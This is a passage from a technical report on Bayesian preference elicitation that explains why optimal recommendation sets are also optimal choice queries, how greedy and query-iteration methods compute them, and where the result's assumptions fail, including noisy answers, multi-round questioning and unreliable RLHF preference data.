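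Boutilier's test problem is a larger version. Six outcomes form a ring, and the user values two neighbouring ones at between 0.9 and 1 and the other four at no more than 0.1. Each of six risky options leads to one of two neighbouring outcomes, with equal chances. A safe option is worth about 0.75. At the start, each risky option is worth 0.35 on average. If the program learns that the user likes the sixth outcome, two pairs remain possible, and the best risky option is worth 0.725. That is still below 0.75, so under the one-step rule the program asks nothing and recommends the safe option. A good sequence of two or three questions identifies the pair, and the matching option is worth 0.95. At Boutilier's cost of 0.02 per question, the net gain is about 0.15 if all the answers are correct.

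V is hard to compute because there are infinitely many possible beliefs. Boutilier fitted a quadratic approximation to V by repeatedly applying the equation to sample beliefs. On a desktop computer of the time, this took more than three hours with four outcomes and six options, and about 38 hours with 20 outcomes and 30 options. Once trained, the program could choose each question in a few hundredths of a second. But the approximation was loose, and the program often got into loops or asked nonsensical questions.

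*Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems* reduces the problem of planning n questions, each with k answers, to choosing a single question with kⁿ answers. Each sequence of answers leads to one recommendation, so planning two comparisons means choosing at most four options to recommend. The equivalent single question is which of those options is best. Existing algorithms for choice queries can then be used, but the number of options grows quickly, from 32 for five comparisons to 1,024 for ten.

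Newer methods avoid solving the whole problem. *Preference Construction* (2025) chooses comparisons by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible sequences of questions and answers and concentrates on the promising ones. If the program searches again after every answer, the person has to wait for the next question.

*PABBO* (2025) does the planning in advance by training a neural network to choose pairs of options for a person to compare. The training method is reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. The network's input is the list of past comparisons and answers, the current step and the total number of steps. Training uses artificial functions with known values, such as random draws from a Gaussian process. The reward at each step is the value of the best option shown so far. The network learns to maximise the total reward over the whole session,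 so it can learn to ask a question that improves the reward only at later steps. If real training data contain only rankings, scores based on the rankings can replace the true values with little effect on the results.

*Topic Modelling Black Box Optimization* (2025) describes a second training task, predicting unseen preferences, which makes learning more stable. The trained network can be reused on new problems without solving a planning problem for each one.

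Unlike EVOI, this reward is high as soon as a session has shown the person a good option, even if the answers do not reveal which of the options shown was the best. The network also learns to do well on average over its practice problems, so it may choose poor questions for a person whose utility function is unlike any in those problems.

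## Recommendation sets that are also the best questions

A shop that shows a customer several laptops at once is both making an offer and asking a question. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, proved that in a single round with error-free answers, the k options that make the best offer also make the best choice query of size k. Good offers are easier to compute than good questions, so with this theorem, finding the query with the highest expected value of information (EVOI) takes much less computation.

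### One set, two values

Let S be a set of k options. Let P(x) be the probability, under the current belief, that the person picks x from S, and let EU(y | x) be the expected utility of option y after that pick.

The expected utility of selection (EUS) measures S as an offer. The person keeps what they pick, so

EUS(S) = Σ P(x) EU(x | x)

where the sum runs over the options in S. The expected posterior utility (EPU) from the previous section measures S as a question. After the person's pick, the learner can recommend any option in the catalogue:

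EPU(S) = Σ P(x) max EU(y | x)

where the maximum is over all options y.

If people never make mistakes, they always take the best option in S. EUS is then the utility of that option, averaged over the belief:

EUS(S) = Σ P(w) max u(x; w)

The sum runs over the possible utility functions and the maximum over the options in S. Price and Messinger proposed this quantity in 2005 for choosing sets of products.

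In the laptop shop, a customer who can choose between x1 and x4 does well whoever they are. The editor takes x1 and the traveller takes x4, each worth 1, and the balanced user takes x4, worth 0.544. The average is 0.848. The same calculation for all six pairs gives the following values:

| Laptops shown | Editor gets | Traveller gets | Balanced gets | EUS | EPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.548 | 0.683 | 0.848 |
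| x1, x3 | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.552 | 0.717 | 0.848 |
| x1, x4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.544 | 0.848 | 0.848 |
| x2, x3 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.552 | 0.584 | 0.848 |
| x2, x4 | 0.600 | 1.000 | 0.548 | 0.716 | 0.835 |
| x3, x4 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.552 | 0.684 | 0.835 |

(The table that Viappiani and Boutilier printed has 0.841 where this one has 0.848, and 0.828 where this one has 0.835, but the weights they state give the values shown here.)

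### Why the top of the ranking makes a poor set

Many recommender systems rank the options by expected utility and show the first k. In the laptop shop, x3 and x2 rank highest, with expected utilities of 0.551 and 0.549. Together they have an EUS of 0.584, the lowest of any pair and only 0.033 more than x3 alone. The pair with the highest EUS is the two laptops at the bottom of the ranking.

The ranking fails because it scores each laptop separately. Both x2 and x3 are compromises, so a customer who is disappointed by one will be disappointed by the other. The second laptop on the list therefore adds almost nothing. The extreme laptops, x1 and x4, are each a bad choice for some customers, but those customers can choose the other one.

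Viappiani and Boutilier point out that the k highest-ranked options would be the best set if people picked from the list at random, because the EUS of a set would then be the average of its options' expected utilities. Showing the top of the ranking therefore amounts to treating the customer's choice as unrelated to their taste.

A good set is diverse in that its options suit different preferences the customer might have. Some recommender systems instead aim for variety in the products' attributes, but two laptops may differ in brand, colour and screen size and still appeal to the same customers. In Price and Messinger's tests on artificial and real data, fast approximate methods for maximising EUS beat the list of individually best options and came very close to the best possible set.

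### The theorem and its proof

Suppose people answer without mistakes, and let S* be a set of size k with the highest EUS. By the theorem, no choice query of size k has a higher EPU than S*, and the EPU of S* equals its EUS. The proof has three steps.

1. *A set is worth at least as much as a question as it is as an offer.* After the person picks x, the learner can always recommend x itself, and it may find something better. So EPU(S) ≥ EUS(S) for every set S.

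2. *Replacing the options turns the value of a question into the value of an offer.* For each x in S, find the best recommendation in the whole catalogue for someone who has picked x, and call it x′. Let T(S) be the set of these recommendations. Now take a person with any utility function w. If the learner asks S as a question, this person picks some x and receives x′. If the learner shows them T(S) as an offer, they can take x′ or any of the other recommendations, whichever they like best. They do at least as well from the offer. This holds for every w, so it holds on average, and EUS(T(S)) ≥ EPU(S).

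3. *Putting the two together.* For any set S of size k,

EPU(S) ≤ EUS(T(S)) ≤ EUS(S*) ≤ EPU(S*)

The first inequality follows from step 2, the second holds because S* has the highest EUS, and the third follows from step 1. So S* is an optimal query. If S = S*, the two ends of the chain are the same, so all the quantities in it are equal, including EUS(S*) and EPU(S*).

If two different picks lead to the same recommendation, T(S) has fewer than k options. With error-free answers this does no harm, because adding any other options to bring the set back up to k cannot lower the EUS.

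The pair x2 and x4 illustrates the second step. Only the traveller picks x4, which is also the best recommendation for them. The editor and the balanced user both pick x2, but the best single laptop for the two of them is x1, so T replaces x2 with x1 and keeps x4. As a question, the old pair was worth 0.835, and the balanced user ended up with x1. When the shop offers x1 and x4, the balanced user takes x4 instead, which is worth 0.038 more to them and raises the average to 0.848.

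The argument holds for any form of utility function and any shape of belief, but it requires that people take the best option on the list. The result weakens when they make mistakes.

### The converse is false

The best offer is always a best question, but the converse is false. For example, the laptops x2 and x3 have the highest possible EPU but the lowest EUS of any pair. The pair works as a question because the editor picks x2 and the other two customers pick x3, which divides them the same way as comparing x1 with x4. The shop can then use the answer to recommend x1 or x4. But a customer who had to buy x2 or x3 would lose 0.264 on average compared with choosing between x1 and x4.

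EPU depends only on how the answers divide the customers, so several sets can tie. EUS also depends on whether the options in the set are worth having. If the editor and the traveller are the only possible customers, every pair of laptops identifies the customer and has an EPU of 1, but the EUS ranges from 0.6 to 1.

A program that maximises EPU directly may therefore return a pair like x2 and x3. This matters if the customer might leave at any moment, as online shoppers do. Maximising EUS yields an equally good question and also protects a customer who takes one of the options and leaves.

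### What else follows

When the learner shows an optimal recommendation set, the option the person picks is the best recommendation the learner can then make. If the customer picks x4 from x1 and x4, they are either the traveller or the balanced user, and x4 is the best single laptop for those two types. The shop therefore does not need separate phases for asking and recommending, and the customer can decide when to stop.

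Asking about imaginary products does not help either. The second step of the proof still works if S contains options that nobody can buy, because T replaces them with real ones. So for any comparison between invented laptops, there is one between real laptops that is at least as good. Viappiani and Boutilier consider this useful in practice, since behavioural researchers often criticise questions about hypothetical products.

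A stronger version covers every other kind of question. According to *Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems*, no question with k possible answers has a higher one-step EVOI than the best question of the form "which of these k options is best?" The reasoning is the same. For any question, the shop can group the customers by the answer they would give, find the best recommendation for each group, and ask the customer to choose among those recommendations instead. For example, the shop could ask whether battery life matters more to the customer than speed. The editor would say no and the other two would say yes, so the question is worth 0.848, the same as comparing x1 with x4.

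A question and the recommendation set it is compared with must have the same number of possible answers. Asking the customer directly which of the three types they are has three answers and is worth 0.851. Asking them to choose between x1, x3 and x4, which include every customer's favourite, is worth the same. Including x3 as the third laptop raises the EUS by only 0.003, because the balanced user likes x4 almost as much.

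### How much computation the theorem saves

EPU is slow to calculate because the program must search the whole catalogue after each possible answer. EUS needs no such search, because the person keeps the option they pick. For a catalogue of n options, the theorem therefore reduces the computation needed to find the best query by a factor of about n in general.

The program still has to check every set of size k. A catalogue of 187 options has 17,391 pairs and more than a million sets of three. Price and Messinger showed that the problem is NP-complete when k can be large, so a fast exact method for long lists is unlikely. But shops usually show only a few products at a time, and two approximate methods are very fast for short lists.

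The greedy method starts with the best single option and keeps adding the option that raises the EUS the most. It works well because EUS is submodular: the more options a set already contains, the less a new one adds. For a person with utility function w, adding option a to the set S raises the utility of their choice by

max(u(a; w) − best utility in S, 0)

The best utility in S never falls as S grows, so this gain never rises. This holds for every w, and therefore on average. In the laptop shop, adding x4 to x1 raises the EUS by 0.329, but adding it to x1 and x3 raises it by only 0.133. The formula has the same form as expected improvement in Bayesian optimisation, except that expected improvement compares a new option with a single incumbent. Here, each possible customer's incumbent is the option they like best in the set so far.

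For pairs, greedy selection achieves at least 75% of the highest possible EUS, provided no utility is negative. Suppose a and b are the best pair. Their EUS is at most the sum of their expected utilities, so the better of the two provides at least half of it alone, and the option that the greedy method picks first is at least that good. If the program then added both a and b, it would close the rest of the gap. Because of diminishing returns, one of them must close at least half of it by itself, so at most a quarter of the total is missing after the second choice. For sets of size k, the guarantee is

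1 − ((k − 1)/k)^k

which is 70% for k = 3 and approaches 63% for long lists. The same percentages hold for the EPU, because a set's EPU is never below its EUS and the two have the same maximum.

In the laptop shop, the greedy method picks x3 and then adds x1. This pair has an EUS of 0.717, or 85% of the maximum, but it is optimal as a question because it isolates the editor.

The guarantee is weaker than it looks because it applies to total utility, not to the gain from asking. Three quarters of 0.848 is 0.636, only 0.085 more than the shop expects from recommending x3 without a question. The best comparison gains 0.297, so the guarantee covers 29% of the possible gain. Adding 1 to every utility would not change the customer's choices, but three quarters of the new maximum would be less than the value of x3 alone, so the guarantee would no longer ensure any gain. The case for greedy selection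 depends more on its performance in simulations.

Query iteration is even faster. It starts with a set S, replaces it with T(S), and repeats until the EUS stops rising. The proof shows that no replacement can make the set worse, either as an offer or as a question. From any pair of laptops, query iteration reaches x1 and x4 in one step.

Viappiani and Boutilier also give an example that takes two steps. There are five options, each with two scores: A (0.35, 0.68), B (0.9, 0.2), C (0, 0.75), D (1, 0) and E (0.5, 0.3). The utility is w times the first score plus 1 − w times the second, and w is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The method behaves as follows if it starts with A and C:

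| Set | EUS | EPU |
|---|---|---|
| A, C | 0.521 | 0.622 |
| B, C | 0.654 | 0.662 |
| A, D | 0.674 | 0.674 |

People who pick C have a low w, and C is the best option for them. People who pick A have a wide range of w, and on average B is better for them than A. The next round divides people differently and leads to A and D, the best of the ten pairs. Each new set has a higher EUS than the EPU of the set before it, as the second step of the proof requires.

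Query iteration can also stop too early, because T leaves some poor sets unimproved, as it does optimal ones. In the worst case, the set contains only the best single recommendation. Everyone picks it, so the answer reveals nothing and T returns the same option. For pairs, query iteration is therefore only guaranteed to reach half of the highest EUS. Viappiani and Boutilier avoid this problem by starting from a set that contains the best single recommendation and the favourites of a few utility functions drawn at random from the belief. Each favourite must beat the options already in the set under the utility function it came from. The starting set is then better than any single recommendation, so query iteration cannot fall back to one. Starting from the greedy set is also safe, since the result cannot be worse than that set.

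In their 2011 summary, Viappiani and Boutilier timed the four methods on two catalogues:

| Method | Work grows with n as | 187 options | 506 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search all sets for the highest EPU | n^(k + 1) | 1,815 seconds | 2 weeks |
| Search all sets for the highest EUS | n^k | 405 seconds | 2 days |
| Greedy selection | n | 1.02 seconds | 0.93 seconds |
| Query iteration | n per round | 0.15 seconds | 0.05 seconds |

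Replacing EPU with EUS made the exhaustive search about 4.5 times faster on the smaller catalogue and 7 times faster on the larger one, far less than the factor of n (187 or 506). A likely reason is that the factor of n assumes a general utility function. If the utility is a weighted sum, a program only needs the average weights of the people who give each answer to score the whole catalogue quickly. Most of the practical gain came from the approximate methods. The guarantee for choosing questions by greedy selection follows from the theorem, and query iteration comes directly from the proof.

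### The version without probabilities

The same result holds for minimax regret, where the learner keeps only the utility functions that fit the answers so far. The learner judges a set as an offer by its worst-case loss, which is the largest difference, under any of these functions, between the utility of the person's favourite option in the catalogue and that of their favourite in the set. It judges a set as a question by the minimax regret that remains after the least helpful answer. Viappiani and Boutilier proved that the set with the smallest worst-case loss as an offer also leaves the smallest regret as a question, and that the two numbers are equal. The proof again replaces each option with the best recommendation for the people who would pick it, this time by the minimax-regret criterion. In the example with five options, E is the safest single recommendation, with a worst-case loss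 of 0.5. Yet every pair that includes E has a worst-case loss of at least 0.45, while the worst-case loss for A and D together is 0.07. The converse fails here too, because A and B are as good a question as A and D but have a worst-case loss of 0.1 as an offer.

### Simulations with rental flats and other catalogues

Viappiani and Boutilier tested both versions on simulated users. Their main catalogue was a real database of 187 student rentals, described by ten features such as price, size and distance to the university. They also used 506 entries from the Boston housing data; an artificial catalogue of 81 products, one for each combination of four features; and a set of configuration problems. In these problems, the program assembles a product from 15 yes-or-no features under random restrictions, which typically leave more than 5,000 possible products.

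Each simulated user had a utility function with random weights. In every round, the program showed k options, the user picked one, and the program updated its belief. The researchers measured the simple regret of the program's best single recommendation, averaged over 20 to 50 users in most tests.

All tests of the minimax-regret version used error-free answers. On the rental data, query iteration with three flats at a time took about 25 rounds on average to find the user's favourite, and about 35 to prove it was the favourite by reducing the minimax regret to zero. With five flats, it took about 10 rounds to find the favourite and 20 to prove it. A program that showed the three flats with the lowest individual worst-case regret took about 50 rounds to prove its recommendation, and for the first 35 it reduced the minimax regret no faster than random sets did. Its recommendations were better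 than this slow progress suggests, but still worse than those from query iteration.

A simpler method did nearly as well as query iteration. It starts with the safest single recommendation and repeatedly adds the option whose absence from the set would cause the user the greatest loss. For pairs of flats, this took 0.7 seconds, compared with 1.9 for query iteration and 37.5 for the exact optimum. For sets of five products in configuration problems, the times were 0.2, 1.2 and 742 seconds respectively.

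Exactly optimal sets did not always perform best over many rounds. On the artificial catalogue, they gradually fell behind query iteration after about 20 questions. Viappiani and Boutilier suspect that many sets there tied on worst-case regret, so the criterion could not separate the informative ones from the rest. In the configuration problems, the optimal pairs led for the first 30 rounds, and then both approximate methods overtook them. The theorem guarantees the best result after one answer, but these tests show that choosing the optimal set in every round does not always produce the best sequence of questions.

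In the Bayesian version, the program represented its belief with 50,000 sampled utility functions. With pairs of flats and error-free answers, greedy selection found the user's favourite after roughly 10 to 15 questions and performed almost as well as an exhaustive search for the highest EUS. Query iteration did somewhat worse, and was slightly better when it started from the carefully sampled sets than from random ones. With three flats at a time, showing those with the highest expected utility did badly in the early rounds but eventually caught up with query iteration. This makes sense because once a user's preferences are fairly well known, the remaining uncertainty is about which of the top few flats is best. With five flats and normally distributed weights, query iteration from sampled starting sets nearly matched greedy selection.

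The researchers also simulated users who answer according to the logistic model, while the program still chose its sets as though answers were error-free. With three flats at a time and few mistakes (g = 20), greedy selection found the user's favourite after about 5 rounds and query iteration after about 8. With more mistakes (g = 5), greedy selection took about 12 rounds and query iteration about 10. On the Boston data with pairs and frequent mistakes, greedy selection got stuck on an inferior house for a small number of users, and its average regret had not reached zero after 30 rounds. Query iteration from sampled starting sets did well in the same test, even though its guarantee is weaker. Viappiani and Boutilier conclude that the guarantees for greedy selection may not be enough in practice.

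Choosing the question was no longer the slow part in these tests. For pairs from the 187 flats, an exhaustive search for the highest EUS took 2.6 seconds, greedy selection took 0.06 and query iteration took 0.01. For sets of three, the exhaustive search took 98 seconds, while the other two methods were hardly slower than they were for pairs. But every four to eight rounds, the program had to spend 30 to 60 seconds drawing a new sample of utility functions to keep its belief accurate.

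The Bayesian program had an important advantage in the simulations because it started with the same distribution from which the researchers had drawn the users, so its initial belief was exactly right. A real shop would have to estimate that distribution from earlier customers. The tests also had no human participants, so they can't show whether people find it harder to choose between options that the program has picked for their value as a question.

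### Larger catalogues and more rounds

In *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2020), Vendrov, Lu and colleagues at Google, including Boutilier, repeated the comparison on more data. They created 5,000 artificial options with ten attributes and simulated users who answered according to the logistic model. The best possible first comparison, found by exhaustive search, had an EVOI of 3.36. Query iteration achieved 3.33 (99% of the best) and greedy selection 3.08 (92%), well above its guaranteed minimum. Both methods needed seven questions to reduce the average regret from 10.45 to 1.

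The next test used 1,682 films and the tastes of 943 real viewers, estimated from their ratings. Average regret started just under 0.3, and the researchers counted the comparisons each method needed to reduce it to 0.03. The exhaustive search reduced regret the fastest over the first two questions but needed six in total, the same as greedy selection and query iteration. A much simpler rule needed only five. It draws two sampled viewers at random and asks the user to choose between their favourite films. Vendrov and colleagues say the exhaustive search lost its lead because it evaluates only one question ahead. When each question offered five films, the leading methods needed three or four questions.

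The simple rule is the sampling step that starts Viappiani and Boutilier's query iteration, without the iteration. It produces sets with a high EUS almost by construction, because each film is some plausible user's favourite. Its success suggests that much of the benefit comes from showing options that suit different plausible users, and that computing the exact optimum adds little over the course of several rounds.

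For very large catalogues, even one pass through all the options is slow. With a million books and 500 sampled readers, greedy selection took 4.3 seconds to choose a pair and 17.6 seconds to choose five books. Vendrov and colleagues instead treat each option as a point that can move freely through the space of attributes. Their program moves the points in directions that raise the EVOI, then uses the replacement step from the proof to turn them into real books. The fastest variant took about 1 second to choose five books. It relies on the theorem to use a single list of points as both the question and the recommendations, whereas the definition of EPU would require two lists.

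The methods with movable points were faster, but their first questions were less valuable. On a catalogue of 200,000 books, those questions had an EVOI of about 0.076, compared with 0.089 for the other methods. The results also depended heavily on where the points started. Points that split the sampled readers into equal groups led to poor comparisons, but starting from the favourite books of random readers brought the regret back to a competitive level.

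Choosing between complete products, such as two films, can be tiring, or impossible for someone who has seen neither. Vendrov and colleagues therefore also tried partial comparisons, such as asking whether someone prefers a comedy or a drama. If people answer both kinds of question without mistakes, partial comparisons cannot have a higher one-step EVOI than the best choice between complete films, but people may find them easier to answer. The program cannot use the EUS shortcut for these questions, because "a comedy" is not something it can recommend, so it has to calculate the EPU itself and search through combinations of attributes. In tests with 100 film attributes, the method with movable points came close to the best question for short lists that mentioned one attribute per film, and greedy selection did better for longer lists with several attributes.

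## Where the equivalence depends on its assumptions

The theorem that the best offer is also a best question rests on five assumptions:

1. People always pick the option they like best.
2. The learner asks one question and then makes its final recommendation.
3. The options in the question are options the person can have.
4. The person has a fixed utility function, and the learner's belief and response model are correct.
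5. Every question costs the same.

Real customers break all five to some degree. For mistakes in the answers, there is a known limit on how much this matters.

### Mistakes in the answers

The result changes little if people slip at a constant rate. Viappiani and Boutilier prove that the best recommendation set with at most k options is then also the best query with at most k options. Fewer than k options can be better because each extra option gives the person another chance to slip. In the laptop shop with e = 0.1, the pair x1 and x4 has an EUS of 0.783. Adding x3, the balanced user's favourite, lowers it to 0.756, whereas without mistakes it would raise the EUS slightly. Greedy selection also has a weaker guarantee here. A randomised version achieves on average at least about 37% of the highest EUS (one divided by Euler's number).

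Under the logistic model, the best offer and the best question can differ, but only by a limited amount. Suppose a person chooses between two options whose utilities differ by z. They pick the worse one with probability 1/(1 + exp(gz)) and then lose z, so the expected loss is

z / (1 + exp(gz))

If z is small, mistakes are frequent but harmless, and if z is large, they are rare. The loss peaks in between, where its derivative is zero:

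1 + exp(gz) = gz exp(gz)

Rearranging gives (gz − 1) exp(gz − 1) = 1/e. The Lambert W function, written L here, gives the solution v = L(y) to the equation v exp(v) = y. So gz − 1 = L(1/e), which is about 0.2785. At the peak, the loss simplifies to (gz − 1)/g. A person who sometimes picks the worse of two options therefore loses at most about 0.2785/g in utility on average. The loss is largest when the options differ in utility by about 1.28/g, where the person picks the wrong one 22% of the time.

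For k options, the largest loss is L((k − 1)/e)/g, which is 0.463/g for three options and about 1.10/g for ten. It occurs when one option is best and the others tie. The average loss under any belief cannot exceed this maximum, so the bound holds for the EUS of any set.

Under the logistic model too, the replacement step from the earlier proof turns the best question into a recommendation set whose EUS, if people choose without mistakes, is at least the question's EPU. Mistakes lower that EUS by at most L((k − 1)/e)/g, the same bound as before. So the EUS of the best recommendation set is at most that much below the EPU of the best question.

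With g = 5, the bound for pairs is 0.056, and the actual loss for x1 and x4 in the laptop shop is 0.011. In the database of rental flats with g = 10, the average loss for a pair was 0.009, compared with a bound of 0.028. In their simulations, Viappiani and Boutilier found no advantage in allowing for mistakes when choosing the sets.

The bound is of no use when answers are very unreliable. The previous section had an example with five options, including A (0.35, 0.68), B (0.9, 0.2), C (0, 0.75) and D (1, 0). The best single recommendation is B, worth 0.550. With g = 1, three of the ten pairs have these values:

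| Options shown | EUS | EPU | EVOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.555 | 0.555 | 0.005 |
| A, D | 0.544 | 0.560 | 0.010 |
| C, D | 0.502 | 0.570 | 0.020 |

The best offer is now A and B, and the best question is C and D. The utilities of A and B never differ by more than 0.55, so at g = 1 customers choose between them almost at random. The utilities of C and D can differ by as much as 1, which makes the answers more reliable. The program then recommends A to people who picked C and B to people who picked D. Asking about A and B has only a quarter of the value of asking about C and D, but a customer who had to take C or D would lose 0.053 on average compared with choosing between A and B. The bound of 0.2785 is too large to guarantee anything here, since it is about fourteen times the value of the best question.

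### More than one round

EPU measures a question's value by the expected quality of the recommendation made right after it is answered. If there is time for a second question, the best set of options to recommend can be a poor first question, even when the user answers without error.

Suppose a bookshop sells a guide to Rome, a guide to Paris, a history of Rome and a history of Paris. Each customer wants exactly one of these, which is worth 1 to them, and all four are equally likely. The shop also sells a guide to Europe, worth 0.4 to customers who want either guide, and a history of Europe, worth 0.4 to customers who want either history. All other books are worth nothing to the customer, and customers who see only books worth nothing to them pick one at random.

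Any two of the four specialised books make the best pair to offer, with an EUS of 0.5. The two books about Europe have an EUS of only 0.4, although their EPU is also 0.5. But the customer's choice between them separates guide readers from history readers, so a second question is certain to find the right book. If the shop starts with two specialised books, its expected utility after two questions is at most 0.75. Starting with the books about Europe lowers expected utility by 0.1 if the customer buys one of the first pair and leaves, but raises it by at least 0.25 if the customer stays for a second question. As in the earlier example with two facts, part of the value of the first answer appears only after the second.

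A learner that always picks the best offer should still find the right option eventually. Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023) prove this in *qEUBO* for pairs from a finite list of options, under some conditions on the learner's belief and the person's mistakes. Each round, their program shows the pair that would be the best offer if people made no mistakes, and its expected simple regret after n queries falls faster than 1/n. The result concerns long sessions, but a customer may answer only three or four questions.

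### Questions about options nobody can have

The proof replaces each option in a question with a real recommendation. This does not help if people can only judge something other than the final options, such as short clips of a robot's movements or lists of attributes. The EUS of two clips does not measure the value of anything the person will receive.

The same problem arises in medicine. In *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026), clinicians compare outcomes, but the decision is between treatments, each of which can lead to many outcomes. The method picks the comparisons that should reveal most about which treatment is better for the patients in question, rather than trying to learn the clinicians' preferences over all outcomes. In a partly simulated group of Parkinson's patients with thirteen outcomes, it reduced the regret of the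 treatment choices for the same number of comparisons. The general definition of EVOI still applies to such questions, but the learner can no longer use EUS as a shortcut.

Under the logistic model, in which people make mistakes, a question about imaginary options can also be better than the best question about real ones, which never happens with error-free answers. In the example with g = 1, suppose the program could ask about two imaginary options that score (10, 0) and (0, 10). Their utilities can differ by as much as 10, so people would seldom choose the wrong one. One answer would be worth 0.118, about six times as much as an answer to the best question about real options and nearly as much as the best error-free answer (0.124). But this calculation assumes that the logistic formula holds even for such extreme options, and real people may be no more reliable when they compare two absurd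 products than when they compare two ordinary ones.

### Unstable tastes

The best set to offer can stay the same even when the shop's beliefs about its customers are fairly inaccurate. If the laptop shop considers the editor and the traveller equally likely, x1 and x4 remain the best pair until its probability for the balanced user exceeds 96%. Leaving out a type of customer is more harmful. A shop that didn't know about travellers would offer x1 and x3. A traveller would pick x3, which is 0.4 worse for them than x4, and the shop would conclude that it was dealing with a balanced user.

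A harder problem is that a person's preferences may depend on which other options are shown. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes two classic effects. In the attraction effect, people choose a product more often when the list also contains a clearly inferior version of it. In the compromise effect, people choose a product more often when adding a third makes it look like the middle option. If a customer picks x3 from a list of x1, x3 and x4, the reason may be that x3 looks like a compromise between x1 and x4. *DeepHalo* (2026) represents such effects by giving each option its own utility plus adjustments for the other options shown, singly and in combination. The learner then has many more unknowns to estimate. Comparing only two options at a time avoids both effects, since each requires a third option.

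There may also be no settled preference to discover. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies sixty years of behavioural research to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's judgements of the models' answers. People often respond without having an opinion, or form one only when asked. In a preference reversal, for example, a person chooses A over B but gives B the higher rating. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. They do not conclude that all such data are worthless. People probably do have genuine preferences when one answer is clearly better, and genuine preferences tend to stay the same over time and under different wordings.

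Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between pairs of chatbot answers and justify their choices. Four times per person, the justification page showed the rejected answer as if the person had chosen it. People failed to report 91% of these 200 swaps, and some went on to praise the rejected answer. The page did not show the two answers side by side, so some of the missed swaps may reflect poor memory for unfamiliar text rather than the lack of a real preference.

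Wu also trained reward models, which predict the answers people prefer, after reversing 30% of the preference labels. The models lost nearly all of their signal when the reversed labels were for the closest calls, but kept most of it when they were for the clearest cases. This is a concern for selection rules that seek out close calls. But the test was harsher than ordinary confusion, because a person who cannot tell two answers apart picks the wrong one half the time, not every time.

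Designers can address this by rewording the question. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment that changed only the wording, to encourage people to answer in the way a particular response model assumes. A program that learned from these answers, using the same response model, reached near-optimal behaviour more often than one that learned from answers to a neutral question. Viappiani and Boutilier note that a recommender has to learn people's preferences whether those preferences existed beforehand or formed during the conversation.

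### The wrong response model

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, points out that a comparison can be hard for two reasons. The options may be almost equally good, or there may be a large difference that is hard to notice, such as a subtle error in a fluent text. In Xing's model, the logarithm of the odds that a person picks x over y is

η + β(u(x) − u(y))

where β measures the person's attention and η is a bias unrelated to the utilities, such as a habit of picking whatever comes first. Both can vary from one pair to the next. If β and η are zero, the answer is a coin toss and reveals nothing about the utilities. A learner that uses the ordinary logistic model would conclude from many such answers that the options are equally good.

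Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. Suppose people compare three texts. They prefer the best text to each of the others 60% of the time, but they prefer the middle text to the worst one 88% of the time, because that difference is easy to see. The majority is right about every pair. But if the learner asks about all pairs equally often, the logistic model ranks the texts by their total win rates. It puts the middle text first, with 40% + 88% = 128%, and the best text second, with 60% + 60% = 120%. More answers in the same proportions would only increase the model's confidence in this wrong order.

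The result also depends on which questions the learner asks. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that fitting the logistic model minimises an average error in which each pair is weighted by how often it appears in the data. If the learner compares the best text with the middle one three times as often as each of the other pairs, the fitted model ranks the best text first. The selection of queries can therefore change the answer when the model is wrong, whereas with a correct model it mainly affects how fast the learner reaches the right answer.

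It is unclear how often this happens in practice. If the logistic model is right, the log-odds around any cycle of comparisons (A over B, B over C, C over A) add up to zero. For the three texts above they do not, even though the majority is right about every pair. Xing looked for such discrepancies in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The discrepancies made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with the 2.5% that chance alone would produce on average. Ignoring them increased the logistic model's loss by only 0.0034 bits per comparison. The votes also came from many people with different prompts, which can produce such discrepancies even if everyone pays full attention.

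Careful selection of queries tends to lose its advantage as the model gets worse. In *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026), the proposed method had much lower regret than methods based on a standard logistic fit when the model was correct or slightly wrong. When the model was badly wrong, many of the methods had similar regret after 1,000 queries. In a regression experiment from *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, a score weighted mostly towards informativeness did worse than random selection when the true curve was cubic and the model was a straight line.

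*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) simulated a robot learning from a person and found that random mistakes had a different effect. They increased the number of queries every method needed, but also increased the relative advantage of active selection. A utility function that was too simple did more lasting damage. With a linear function, the robot still mispredicted more than 10% of preferences when it stopped improving, whereas with a Gaussian process it kept improving.

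A learner can at least avoid guessing how often people make mistakes. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) describes a method that learned a simulated person's utility function more efficiently than a version that fixed the scale of the errors in advance.

### The effort of answering

If questions take different amounts of effort to answer, the learner should maximise EVOI minus a penalty for that effort. The best offer may then no longer be the best question. With error-free answers, asking the laptop customer whether battery life matters more than speed has exactly the same EVOI as asking them to compare x1 with x4. It saves the customer from reading two specifications, so it is the better question if the customer will not buy from the list. Adding x3 to x1 and x4 raises the value of the question by only 0.003. If the effort of reading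 about a third laptop outweighs that gain, the shop should leave it out.

The response models in this report also force people to choose one option. In the Chatbot Arena data, 31% of the votes were ties, which Xing excluded from the analysis. Ties can be informative. Suppose laptop customers answer "about the same" whenever the utilities differ by less than 0.05. Comparing x1 with x4 then distinguishes all three customers, because only the balanced user gives that answer. The information gain rises from 0.918 to 1.585 bits, although the EVOI rises only from 0.297 to 0.300.

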